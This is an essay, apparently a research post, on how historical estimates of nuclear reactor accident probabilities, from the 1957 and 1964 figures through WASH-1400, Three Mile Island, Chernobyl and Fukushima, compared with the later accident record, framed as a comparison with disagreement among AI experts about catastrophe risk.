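The 1957 figures gave opponents of nuclear power a strong argument, and in 1964 the Joint Committee asked the AEC to update them. One member expected the containment buildings and safety systems of newer plants to produce a better result. Frank Pittman, the AEC's head of reactor research, had warned that the result might be worse because reactors were now larger, and he was right. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the new worst case as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage.

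The AEC hoped that a low probability would put these figures in context and hired the Planning Research Corporation to calculate one. From quite limited operating data, the company concluded that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of reactor operation. Wellock notes that a country with 1,000 reactors might then have two major accidents every year. But the estimate was only an upper limit, and by the rule of three, supporting even that limit requires 1,500 reactor-years without a major accident.

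A second estimate, based on judgement, failure data and diagrams of the plant's systems, put the probability of an accident between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year, or one in 100 million years to one in ten million billion years. Bartel notes that the longer period is about 700,000 times the age of the universe. He attributes this range to the contractor as well. Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, treats it as separate from the contractor's estimate, and Bartel's booklet is based partly on a lecture by Wellock.

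The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 200,000, although the same agency obtained them for the same report. The first was based closely on operating data and could not rule out frequent accidents. The second relied on judgement and diagrams where data were missing, and implied that accidents were almost impossible. According to Bartel, the AEC attributed much of the error to the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures. Its regulatory staff decided the estimates were useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

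### Confidence changes its grounds

Until 1966, experts who were confident that a reactor would not harm the public could cite its containment building. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later recalled that they had counted on the building to hold in the radioactivity from even the worst accident, so there would be no consequences outside. Then, during the review of two large reactors planned for Illinois and New York, experts realised that a melting core might burn through the reactor vessel and breach the building, which they called the China syndrome. Weinberg said that they now had to argue that a severe accident was possible but extremely improbable.

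No new operating record supported that argument, but much of the industry remained just as confident. General Electric wanted to make emergency cooling so reliable that designers could assume it would work, and an AEC task force agreed that this could make a meltdown too unlikely to be credible. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry organisation, opposed research into extreme accidents, arguing that the industry would not allow a major meltdown. This confidence led the AEC to shift its safety research away from how molten cores behave and towards tests of emergency cooling. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, calculated that nuclear power was safer than almost any other technology. He blamed overly cautious nuclear experts for creating "nuclear hypochondriacs".

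E. P. Epler, a consultant, put the chance that an emergency shutdown would fail at one in 1,000. He argued that the industry had made itself dangerously dependent on the shutdown system, because it was not preparing for a melted core and so had no other way to protect the public. Each plant had about one disturbance a year that required a shutdown, so at Epler's rate 1,000 reactors would have about one failed shutdown a year. All four American reactor manufacturers replied that such a failure was not credible. The AEC's staff also used Epler's figure, which was about 400 billion times as high as General Electric's estimate of one in 400 trillion.

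Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called General Electric's estimate "nonsense" and told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". A consultant to the AEC's safety committee agreed, and found the staff's figure entirely reasonable. Hanauer also doubted probability analysis in general. He wrote that it did not yet give adequate assurance that analysts had considered every failure mode, that their models matched how severe accidents would happen, or that they had enough failure-rate data. These objections apply to the staff's estimate too. The dispute remained unresolved for 15 years.

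The AEC continued to rely on very low probabilities. A 1970 environmental law required it to describe the possible effects of new plants, and it left out the most severe accidents because it judged their probability to be 10⁻⁸, too low to be credible. This figure was the pessimistic end of the range that its staff had dismissed as useless five years earlier. The new Environmental Protection Agency pressed the AEC for a better basis than judgement, and in 1971 a federal court ordered the AEC to consider a broader range of hazards. Such pressure led to the Reactor Safety Study.

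### What the lack of data left open

Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous review of Wellock's book on the subject, argues that without shared failure data, scientists, industry and the public could each believe what they wanted. The manufacturers' behaviour supports this, since they were the ones who said a failed shutdown was not credible. But self-interest does not explain everyone's views, because McCullough and colleagues were eager to see reactors develop quickly and were still among the most cautious. General Electric itself had failed to produce a credible accident probability in the 1950s, and its staff admitted in 1964 that they still had no working model.

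The confident experts understood much of the physics, and until 1966 they had good reason to trust the containment. But their confidence cannot have come from a long record of commercial operation, because there wasn't one yet. This counts against the historical part of the proposed explanation, which says that engineers were confident because their operating record justified it.

Nuclear experts without an operating record disagreed enormously, and some refused to give a number at all, so the lack of a record could well help explain why AI experts disagree. It cannot by itself explain why an AI expert gives a 10% probability of catastrophe when General Electric, also without a record, put the probability of a failed shutdown at one in 400 trillion. The AI expert must have some further reason for choosing a high number, such as a view about what future systems will be able to do or how hard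 they will be to control.

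## How far off were the reactor figures before Three Mile Island?

The Atomic Energy Commission started the Reactor Safety Study in 1972 and hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead it. Wellock reports that Rasmussen warned beforehand of "a significant lack of precision in our final result". Stephen Hanauer, who had dismissed General Electric's probabilities as fake, wondered whether the agency dared to begin before anyone knew how to do such a study.

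Others at the agency already knew what result they wanted. James Ramey, by then a commissioner, joked that if the study showed the loss of even one human life, he was against it. In May 1973 Rasmussen gave the commissioners a rough estimate that a core melt with serious health effects would happen about once in a million reactor-years. His team had done little of the detailed analysis, but the commissioners were used to hearing that figure, and they let him continue.

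### One core melt in 20,000 reactor-years

The *Reactor Safety Study* took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had just taken over the regulation of reactors, published the final version in 1975. Engineers often call it WASH-1400, after its report number. The team analysed two plants that were about to start up, Surry 1 in Virginia and Peach Bottom 2 in Pennsylvania. Surry has a pressurised water reactor, in which the water that cools the core stays liquid, and Peach Bottom has a boiling water reactor, in which the water turns to steam. Almost all American power reactors were one of these two types.

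The team had planned to rely on fault trees, but found that these could not represent how a plant's safety systems affect one another during an accident, so they added event trees. Each event tree began with a pipe break of a certain size, a burst reactor vessel or a transient (any disturbance that requires the reactor to shut down). The team calculated the probabilities from failure rates for pumps, pipes and valves and estimates of how often operators and maintenance crews make mistakes.

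The team then added up the paths that ended in a melted core. Its categories of core melt add up to about 6 in 100,000 reactor-years for the pressurised water reactor and 3 in 100,000 for the boiling water reactor. The team treated the difference as smaller than the uncertainty in the analysis and gave one rounded figure for both, 5 in 100,000, or one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. It expected the United States to have 100 reactors by about 1980, which would mean a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year.

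The sudden break of a large pipe, the standard design-basis accident, contributed little to either total. In the boiling water reactor, nearly all of the total came from transients after which either the reactor failed to shut down, as Epler had feared, or the plant failed to remove the heat that fuel keeps producing after shutdown. In the pressurised water reactor, holes between half an inch and two inches across accounted for about half of the most frequent category of core melt.

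In 1972 and 1973 there were few failure reports from commercial reactors, so the team took some of its data from outside the nuclear industry. Robert Bernero, the regulator's director of risk analysis, said that the pipe failure rates came from comparisons with oil refineries, according to the transcript of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Discussion of ORNL Report, "Potential Precursors to Severe Core Damage"* (1982). The team argued that a risk estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten and still be useful. They also reported that their calculated failure probabilities for whole systems closely matched experience wherever anyone had measured them. Earlier calculations had generally failed that check because their probabilities were far too low to believe.

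Nobody could check the core melt figure itself in the same way. Reactors of these types had run commercially for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the rule of three, that record supports only an upper limit of about one in 67 per reactor-year, about 300 times the study's figure. The team argued that the true rate must be much lower than one in 1,000, partly because power reactors had not had even small accidents or abnormally hot fuel. This inference is reasonable, since a plant that often came close to melting its core should sometimes show overheated fuel. But safeguards can also fail when they aren't needed, without causing the fuel to overheat.

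The team did not expect most core melts to harm the public. They calculated that only about one in 170 would kill more than ten people soon afterwards. They estimated that an accident with at least ten such deaths would happen once in three million reactor-years, and their worst case, with 3,300 deaths, once in a billion. The study thus made core melts look about 50 times as frequent as the old one-in-a-million figure, but deaths from them very unlikely. In Wellock's account, even the draft figure of one in 17,000 was high enough to end the influence of the one-in-a-million figure on regulators.

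### A range that was too narrow

The team put the uncertainty in the core melt frequency at a factor of five in either direction, which gave a range of one in 100,000 to one in 4,000. They described common-cause failures as their most uncertain area. At first there had seemed to be too many possible interactions between components to examine, but they believed they had ruled out the vast majority as insignificant. They admitted that nobody could prove the list of accidents complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would change the total much.

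Little of this caution reached the executive summary. According to one of its charts, an accident at one of 100 nuclear plants would kill 1,000 people about as often as a meteorite would, once in a million years. The summary drew the curve for reactor accidents, which came from a model, beside those for air crashes and fires, which have a long record from which to calculate frequencies.

After strong criticism of the study, the regulator appointed a review committee in 1977 under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. According to Wellock's short piece for students, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*, the committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and some of the language "incoherent", and objected to the "soothing tones" of the study's summary. It also concluded that the study had greatly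 understated the error bounds on its probabilities.

This kind of model can easily produce too narrow a range. Suppose a path to core melt needs three failures, and the analyst knows the probability of each to within a factor of five. If the three errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the probability of the whole path is uncertain by a factor of about 16. If they have a common source, such as overrating the maintenance crews, all three estimates can be wrong in the same direction, and the factor is 125. Adding up many paths does little to reduce the uncertainty when the same misjudgment affects every one of them.

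The committee objected to the range but did not settle whether the central figure was too high or too low. It thought that accident sequences the study had missed might add slightly to the overall risk, but it recommended that analysts apply the study's methods to precursors as they occurred in real plants. The regulator accepted the findings in January 1979 and told its staff to be cautious with probabilistic risk assessment. Tom Murley, a staff member, later recalled that the decision had "a chilling effect".

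### The accident

On 28 March 1979, Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost the water supply that carried heat away from its reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The operators did not realise the valve was open, misjudged how much water the reactor contained, and cut back the emergency cooling. By the time they had closed a backup valve and restored the flow, about half the core had melted.

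Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, attributes the crisis to mistakes, oversights and misjudgements, and notes that the plant did not release enough radiation to seriously threaten its neighbours' health. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near meltdown, had opened in American cinemas twelve days before the accident. Pronuclear groups had sent news organisations information packets insisting that an accident like the one in the film was highly unlikely.

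Rasmussen's team had described the main elements of the Three Mile Island accident four years earlier. Small leaks and operator error were among the leading contributors to their risk estimate, and their list of failures included a relief valve sticking open. General Electric had also argued in the 1960s that regulators concentrated on design-basis accidents and overlooked small mishaps that could become serious. The accident therefore restored the reputation of risk assessment. Official inquiries called for using it more, and by 1982 the regulator's chairman was calling it important to licensing and to the design of new reactors.

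An analyst can identify the right kind of accident without calculating its frequency correctly. For example, someone could list every way a house might burn down and still be wrong by a factor of 50 about how often houses burn.

### Which event to count

By March 1979, American commercial reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years. At the study's rate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time was about 2%. An accident this early was unlikely but possible if the study was right. At the highest rate in the study's range, one in 4,000, the chance was about 10%.

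If the true rate was below one in 7,800 per reactor-year, an accident within 400 reactor-years had less than a 5% chance. By that standard, the accident contradicts the study's central figure but not its full range. One accident in 400 reactor-years is 50 times the study's central figure, but a rate based on a single event is a very rough estimate.

Researchers at Los Alamos, a government laboratory, judged the study more favourably in *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400*. They found that the study's probability for "such a release", meaning a release of radioactivity of the size seen at Three Mile Island, was consistent with the accident having happened. The study expected small releases much more often than core melts. For pressurised water reactors, it estimated about 4 releases in its mildest category per 10,000 reactor-years. If all 400 reactor-years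 had come from reactors of that type, the chance of at least one such release would have been about 15%.

| Event | Study's rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least one in 400 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Release in the mildest category, pressurised water reactor | 1 in 2,500 | 15% |
| Core melt, top of the range | 1 in 4,000 | 10% |
| Core melt, central figure | 1 in 20,000 | 2% |
| Ten or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million | 0.01% |

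Both comparisons are fair for their own purposes. The Los Alamos result could reassure someone who lived near a reactor and wanted to know how much radiation to expect. It was the wrong test of how well engineers could predict the loss of a core, because the study assigned its mildest releases to accidents in which the core did not melt. At Three Mile Island, a badly damaged core produced a release of the size that the study associated with much milder accidents.

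The 2% figure is also an imperfect comparison, because a core melt in the study normally meant that the molten fuel would eventually melt through the concrete floor or that the containment would fail in some other way. At Three Mile Island, the operators restored cooling while the fuel was still inside the steel vessel. Accidents that stop partway must be more frequent than those that run to the end, so the study's model would have given a chance above 2% for an accident at least as bad as this one. The study did not publish a frequency for such partial melts, so it is impossible to say how far above.

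### How much one accident should change an estimate

In 1979, George Apostolakis and Ali Mosleh proposed estimating the core melt frequency with a Bayesian method that used expert opinion as the prior and updated it with the sparse operating record.

The study's own figures, a median of one in 20,000 with a factor of five on either side, can serve as an example of such an opinion if they are treated as a lognormal distribution. Counting Three Mile Island as one core melt in 400 reactor-years raises the median to about one in 8,000, some two and a half times the original. If those 400 reactor-years had passed without an accident, the median would have fallen by only about 3%.

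If the Lewis committee was right that the range was too narrow, and we widen it tenfold at each end while keeping the same starting median, the same accident raises the median to about one in 1,300, roughly 15 times the original figure. Two analysts who both start at "one in 20,000" can therefore draw very different lessons from the same event, and the one who was more certain beforehand has to treat it mostly as bad luck. If the study's error bounds were too narrow, readers who accepted them would also learn too little from experience.

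The nuclear industry defended the narrower range. *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal paper named after the study's report number, reports that the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research organisation, concluded that the error bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly understated". The institute compared the study with the records of American commercial reactors, of similar reactors worldwide, and of both groups combined with the US Navy's reactors. It concluded that the study's median could be too low by at most a factor of four, which would put the core melt frequency at no more than one in 5,000.

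That is a strong claim for the experience available at the time. By the rule of three, a limit of one in 5,000 would need 15,000 reactor-years without a core melt to support it. Counting the navy's reactors lengthens the record, but they are smaller than commercial reactors and run under military discipline, so they are weaker evidence about a utility's plant. The argument also relied on experience that the institute expected reactors to accumulate in future. It holds only if Three Mile Island does not count as a core melt, or counts as an unlucky one.

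### Warnings in the record

On 24 September 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a very similar accident happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. Davis-Besse lost its feedwater, a relief valve stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. But the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and after about twenty minutes someone noticed the open valve and stopped the leak. The fuel was unharmed. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to warn the operators of its other reactors, but the warning had not reached Three Mile Island by March 1979.

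The 1977 event at Davis-Besse was a reason for alarm because it showed that the valve could stick, that trained operators could respond in the wrong way, and that the two failures could happen together. The plant's low power and an observant operator kept it from becoming an accident. A tally of core melts therefore counts that year as one more reactor-year without an accident, and so as a small reason for confidence.

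President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, found that after many years of operation with no evidence of harm to the public, the belief that nuclear plants were sufficiently safe had become a conviction. This partly supports the idea that experience made nuclear engineers confident. But 400 reactor-years without an accident would have justified only the claim that the rate was below about one per 133 reactor-years. That limit allows a core melt every sixteen months in a fleet of 100 reactors, so any greater confidence had to come from the engineering or from habit.

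### Counting near misses

The Lewis committee's recommendation about precursors led Oak Ridge National Laboratory to begin a study in the year of the accident. American plants had to report failures and unusual events to the regulator, and they filed about 19,400 reports for 1969 to 1979. *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) describes the search through the reports for these near misses.

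The reviewers first read summaries of the reports and kept 529 for detailed review. They looked for complete failures of a safety system when it was needed or tested, several failures occurring together, and unusual events such as a total loss of outside power. They discarded single faults that a backup covered and ordinary shutdowns that went as planned. They classified 169 of the 529 events as precursors.

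They then estimated how likely each precursor had been to end in severe core damage. If a disturbance had occurred, such as a stuck relief valve, they used an event tree to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would fail. If a safeguard had been out of order while the plant was running normally, they also had to estimate the chance of a disturbance during that time. They judged 52 precursors significant, meaning the probability of severe core damage was at least one in 1,000.

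The method counts each of these probabilities as a fraction of an accident. If the remaining safeguards would have failed one time in 200, the event adds a two-hundredth of an accident to the total. Forty such events in 400 reactor-years would add up to a fifth of an accident, or a rate of one per 2,000 reactor-years, even if no core had been damaged. The method thus includes information from near misses like Davis-Besse, which a count of melted cores leaves out.

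Minarick and Kukielka estimated 1.7 to 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or roughly one every 220 to 590 reactor-years. This is 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure for core melts. The three largest contributions to the estimate came from Three Mile Island, a loss of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California, and a fire among the control cables at Browns Ferry in Alabama.

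The estimate and the 1975 figure again cover different events, because severe core damage includes cases in which the core does not melt completely. Three Mile Island also accounted for about half of the estimate. The near misses alone would still have given a rate about 17 to 45 times the 1975 figure, so the gap was not due only to that accident.

Some of the results agreed with those of Rasmussen's team, and many of the frequencies of initial events and failure probabilities of safety systems were within a factor of ten of the values it used in 1975. The team had been right to worry about leaks, but Bernero told the regulator's commissioners in July 1982 that small leaks had turned out to be about ten times as frequent as it assumed. It had also been right to worry about operators, since about 38% of the significant precursors involved human error.

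### How reliable was the new figure?

The estimate depended on many judgements. For example, Minarick and Kukielka assumed a 90% chance that operators would restore a failed system in time if they could do it easily from the control room, and a 50% chance if someone had to go to the equipment. Moving an event from the harder group to the easier one cuts its contribution by a factor of five. They also tested their screening by going through a random tenth of the reports again, and Minarick told the commissioners that they had probably found about 83% of the precursors. The missing ones would have raised the total. But Bernero thought some of the probabilities given to the known precursors were too high.

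William Cottrell, who directed the centre at Oak Ridge where they worked, wrote in the report's preface that the estimate might be too low by a factor of two or three, or too high by a factor of ten or even a hundred. Dividing the estimate by a hundred gives 1.7 to 4.5 in 100,000, slightly below the 1975 figure. Cottrell thought it quite likely that the two studies did not differ significantly, given the uncertainty. With ranges this wide, the lack of a significant difference is little evidence for either figure.

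The report was controversial enough that Minarick and Kukielka's employer, Science Applications, set up a separate review team. In *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983) accepted the method as a way of finding and ranking dangerous events, and noted that it had put Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco near the top, as expected. But they regarded the overall frequency as only a rough indicator of the industry's past performance. The estimate combined data from plants of different designs, and plants had often corrected a fault after reporting it, so the old failure rate no longer applied to them. The reviewers advised against confidently treating the estimate as an absolute accident frequency or using it to predict the future.

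The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after the accident, went further and judged the estimate about 30 times too high. Dividing by 30 gives between one in 7,000 and one in 18,000 per reactor-year, close to the Reactor Safety Study's figure. But at those rates, the chance of at least one severe accident in 400 reactor-years was between 2% and 6%, and one had occurred. Even if the industry was right about the weaknesses of individual event trees, it could still have trouble explaining the accident.

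The 1975 figure was probably too low for the American plants of the 1970s. The industry's limit of a factor of four and Minarick and Kukielka's 34 to 90 are so far apart partly because they cover different events and partly because a single accident can be interpreted in very different ways. For severe core damage, an error of a factor of ten or more fits the near misses better than a factor of two or three. The record is much less informative about a complete core melt, since none had occurred.

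Even a correct figure for the 1970s would soon have been out of date. In August 1982 the regulator sent the new estimate to the boards deciding on licences for more than a dozen plants. Purple (1982), an acting assistant director for licensing, stressed in the covering memo, *Board Notification*, that the estimate was a contractor's assessment of past plants and not the agency's position. He added that changes the agency had required after Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and two other incidents should mitigate about 85% of the risk. If those changes removed that share entirely, the remaining rate would be between one in 1,500 and one in 3,900, still 5 to 13 times the 1975 figure. The 85% was a forecast, made before the modified plants had run long enough to test it.

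## What did Chernobyl and the later reactor record show?

Soviet officials were just as confident in public about their reactors. In *Nuclear power in the Soviet Union*, a 1983 article for the IAEA's bulletin, Semenov described the RBMK, the graphite reactor that the country was building at Chernobyl and several other sites. He argued that a serious loss of coolant was "practically impossible" because an RBMK has more than 1,000 separate cooling channels instead of one large pressure vessel. He had worked at the first Soviet nuclear power plant and headed the IAEA's department of nuclear energy and safety, but the views in the article were his own.

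By the end of 1982, the Soviet Union had ten large RBMKs, with roughly 35 reactor-years of operation combined, going by the dates in Semenov's table. Even with no accidents, a record of that length would only rule out accident rates above about one in 12 per reactor-year, so Semenov's confidence had to come from the design. A single burst channel was indeed a small accident, but the space around the core could withstand the steam from only two. If more burst at once, the pressure could lift the 2,000-tonne cover off the reactor and sever the remaining channels, as happened at Chernobyl in 1986.

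Two months before that accident, *Soviet Life*, the Soviet embassy in Washington's English-language magazine, ran *Peace and Plenty in Pripyat* (Rylskii, 1986), an article about the plant and its town. In it, Ukraine's power minister, Vitalii Skliarov, put the odds of a meltdown at "one in 10,000 years". The plant's chief engineer, Nikolai Fomin, said that even if the incredible happened, automatic systems would shut the reactor down within seconds. The magazine was meant to make the country look good abroad, so the article is weak evidence of what Soviet engineers believed in private. Skliarov did not explain where his figure came from. If he meant one reactor, his estimate of the risk was twice the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for American plants, so a reader comparing the two would have had no reason to think him overconfident.

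Some outsiders did have doubts. After the accident, when doubts were easier to express, Time's *Deadly Meltdown* quoted Robert Sachs, a Chicago physicist who supported nuclear power. He said people who knew Soviet safety policy had wondered how the country had avoided a big accident for so long.

### What the designers knew

Steam slows the chain reaction in most reactors, but in an RBMK it can speed the reaction up, because the graphite sustains the reaction and the water mostly absorbs neutrons. More power then makes more steam, which makes more power. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the agency's safety advisers, the design documents stated that steam would slow the reaction both at first and in steady operation. Calculations after the accident showed that this was true of fresh fuel but not of the partly used fuel in a reactor that had been running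 for some time.

The first warning came on 30 November 1975, when an accident at Leningrad Unit 1, the first large RBMK, released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. A government commission examined the design and called for more work on whether the emergency shutdown was adequate, and the Kurchatov Institute, a leading nuclear research centre, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system. A later Soviet commission, whose report the IAEA reprinted, concluded that the 1976 investigators had understood that the design was at fault. Nobody told the operators of the other RBMKs, and Chernobyl still had no faster shutdown system in 1986.

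Another warning concerned the control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction when operators lower them into the core. In an RBMK, a length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of most rods. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the rod came down again, the graphite first pushed this water out of the bottom of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there briefly sped up.

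Engineers measured this effect in late 1983, during start-up tests at Ignalina Unit 1 in Lithuania and at Chernobyl Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded. The project's scientific manager warned that an emergency shutdown at half power might make the reaction stronger, and thought a more thorough analysis would probably find other dangerous situations. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants about the effect and said he would change the design, but he did not. He also recommended limiting how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but the plants did not adopt the limit. The IAEA's advisers report a widespread belief that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur.

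Chernobyl's staff could not have learned from the Leningrad accident, because the authorities had kept its real cause from them. The chief design engineer had, however, circulated the Ignalina finding, and one of the tests had taken place at Chernobyl itself, but nobody acted on the finding.

On the night of 25 April 1986, the staff of Unit 4 began a test to see whether a turbine could keep the cooling pumps running while it slowed down. They could not reach the planned power of 700 megawatts, so they went ahead at 200, with almost all the control rods withdrawn. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but the operators thought this limit was meant to keep the power evenly spread. Later calculations showed that with the equivalent of seven rods in the core, an emergency shutdown would strengthen the reaction for the first eight seconds. During the test, four of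 the eight pumps slowed down and steam in the core increased. The rods then began to move in for an emergency shutdown, and the power surged and destroyed the reactor. The IAEA's advisers say that nobody knows for certain what started the surge, but that the rods were probably decisive. The rods took 18 seconds to enter the core fully, and after the accident engineers developed a shutdown system that took 2.5 seconds.

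In August 1986 Soviet experts told the IAEA that the operators had caused the accident through an unlikely combination of rule violations, and the agency's advisers found this plausible. By 1992 the advisers had learned that some of these actions, such as running below 700 megawatts, had broken no rule. They put more emphasis on the reactor's design, although they still judged the operators harshly. This change affects how we should judge the low accident probabilities that officials had given. If the accident required a rare series of human errors, an estimate of one in 10,000 might have been fair and the accident bad luck. But the Soviet commission thought the reactor's properties probably made emergencies inevitable, in which case the estimate was wrong.

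### Fukushima and the height of a wave

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had prepared the plant for a tsunami of about six metres. In 2008 the company's own calculations had shown that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but it had not raised the plant's defences.

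The plant had enough backup equipment for a smaller wave. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) reports that the plant had 13 backup diesel generators and that the tsunami disabled all but one. If each generator had a one in ten chance of failing in a year, and they failed independently, 12 would fail together about once in 100 billion years. This calculation did not apply because the failures had a common cause, the tsunami.

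Engineers had to look for evidence of the danger in the history and geology of the coast, because the plant's operating record could not have revealed it. If such a wave comes once in 1,000 years on average, a plant has a 96% chance of running for 40 years without one. In Chernobyl's case, the warnings came from the operation of the reactors themselves, within a decade of the first large RBMK's start-up.

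### Counting melted cores

Several researchers have compared the number of core damage accidents with the calculated frequencies. Raju counted eight damaged reactors in 15,247 reactor-years through 2012. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted four core melt accidents in 14,766 reactor-years. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, counted ten in 14,500 and compared them with a 2008 Electric Power Research Institute estimate of one per 50,000 reactor-years for American plants. Raju also collected the manufacturers' figures for two new reactor designs, Areva's EPR and Westinghouse's AP1000, and the operator's figure for two Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam in India.

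| Source of the figure | Basis | Reactor-years per core damage accident |
|---|---|---|
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque | 10 observed accidents | 1,450 |
| Raju, counting each reactor | 8 observed | 1,906 |
| Raju, counting Fukushima once | 6 observed | 2,541 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 observed | about 3,700 |
| US regulator's study of five plants, 1990 | calculated average | about 11,000 |
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | calculated | 20,000 |
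| Electric Power Research Institute, 2008 | calculated | 50,000 |
| Areva's EPR | calculated | 1.4 million |
| Westinghouse's AP1000 | calculated | 2 million |
| Kudankulam | calculated | 10 million |

Rose and Sweeting's 95% confidence interval runs from one accident in 1,442 reactor-years to one in 13,548. Even the lowest rate in that range is higher than the 1975 and 2008 estimates.

The gap is far larger for new designs. Raju first assumed that all rates were equally plausible, then updated on the record, counting Fukushima as one accident. He found a probability of about 4 in 10²⁴ that the true rate was as low as one in ten million. This is overwhelming evidence about the reactors he counted, but no EPR or AP1000 was running at the time. The new designs might really be safer, just as a new car might be safer than the average car of the past 50 years. The past record does give a reason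 to distrust the manufacturers' figures, because earlier calculations by the same method look too low, but it cannot show how wrong the new figures are. Experience with the new reactors won't show this for a long time either, since it would take six million reactor-years without core damage to support a rate of one in two million.

Raju also argues that India's debate over who should pay for accidents shows that the industry doesn't trust its own figures. This is weaker evidence, because the size of a possible loss was enough to deter American companies in the 1950s.

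### Which accidents belong in the count

The counts differ partly because there is no official public list. Rose and Sweeting report that countries must tell the IAEA about events at level 2 or above on its seven-level severity scale, but the agency makes these data public for only 12 months. Researchers therefore have to compile their own lists from newspapers, journals and books. Only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima appear on both Raju's list and the one by Rose and Sweeting. Raju also includes two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France, one of which melted 50 kilograms of fuel, and one at Greifswald in East Germany. Rose and Sweeting leave these out but include a 1967 accident near Dumfries in Scotland.

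The estimated chance of an accident also depends heavily on what counts as one. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) gives a 14% historical frequency of at least one accident at the top level of the IAEA's scale in any five-year period, and a 67% probability of at least one at level 4 or above.

Lists made from published reports can also make open countries look dangerous. Rose and Sweeting found that the number of known incidents and accidents was roughly proportional to reactor-years in every country except the United States, which had 54 when they expected about 15. They could not tell whether American plants had more accidents or whether people there were more likely to hear about them. The Soviet Union's treatment of Leningrad suggests that reporting could account for much of the difference.

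Researchers also disagree about whether Fukushima was one accident or three. Raju counts three, because each of the three reactors adds to the total of reactor-years. Rose and Sweeting count one, because a single earthquake and tsunami caused all three meltdowns. Counting three is right for estimating how many cores the world should expect to lose. But it is misleading in a statistical test, because the usual formulas treat each accident as separate evidence about the rate, and the second and third meltdowns add little evidence beyond the first.

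In a French newspaper article from June 2011, an engineer and an economist counted four reactor explosions in 14,000 reactor-years, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. They multiplied this rate by Europe's 143 reactors and by 30 years, got 1.22, and concluded that an accident in Europe was certain. But as Escobar Rangel and Lévêque point out, a probability cannot be more than one. The 1.22 is the expected number of accidents, which corresponds to a 70% chance of at least one if accidents are independent. If the three Fukushima explosions count as one accident, the chance drops to 46%.

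### Old designs, new designs and the trend

The usual objection to pooling all the world's reactors is reasonable here, because the Chernobyl accident depended on properties of the RBMK that most reactors lack. The Saint-Laurent reactors, like the RBMK, used graphite, and France has since retired their type. Excluding graphite reactors leaves three of Raju's six events: Three Mile Island, Greifswald and Fukushima. If non-graphite reactors account for about 80% of the world's operating experience, the rate falls from one event in 2,541 reactor-years to roughly one in 4,000.

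Sorting reactors this way can mislead, because if analysts drop each design after it fails, the remaining designs will always have a clean record. In 1983 Semenov listed safety among the RBMK's advantages, and a supporter of nuclear power would have had no reason at the time to exclude it from the count. Leaving Chernobyl out makes sense when predicting accidents at a modern American plant. But it belongs in any test of how well nuclear experts judged their own plants, because the people responsible for it were among those experts.

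Pooling can also hide improvements in safety. Most of the ten accidents that Escobar Rangel and Lévêque counted happened early, when far fewer reactors were running. When they let the accident rate change over time, it fell by about 11% a year, halving about every six years. Their estimate for 2011 was about one accident in 31,000 reactor-years, close to the calculated figures.

That estimate includes Fukushima, which more than tripled it. Before the accident, the same method would have given about one in 100,000, or a 0.4% chance of an accident in 2011 among the world's 433 reactors, so Fukushima would have surprised anyone who trusted the trend. If the accident rate is assumed to be constant, Fukushima raises the estimate by only 8%. In the more elaborate model that Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer, it raises the risk for the following year tenfold. With ten accidents in more than 50 years,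 the estimate depends more on the choice of model than on the data.

Less serious events are more common, so they show the trend more clearly. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 accidents at nuclear facilities of all kinds and estimated the cost of each. The rate of events costing more than $20 million fell from the 1970s, dropped sharply after Chernobyl, and then levelled off at an estimated two or three per 1,000 reactor-years. The median cost of these events fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the worst losses grew, and Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the total cost of all 174 accidents.

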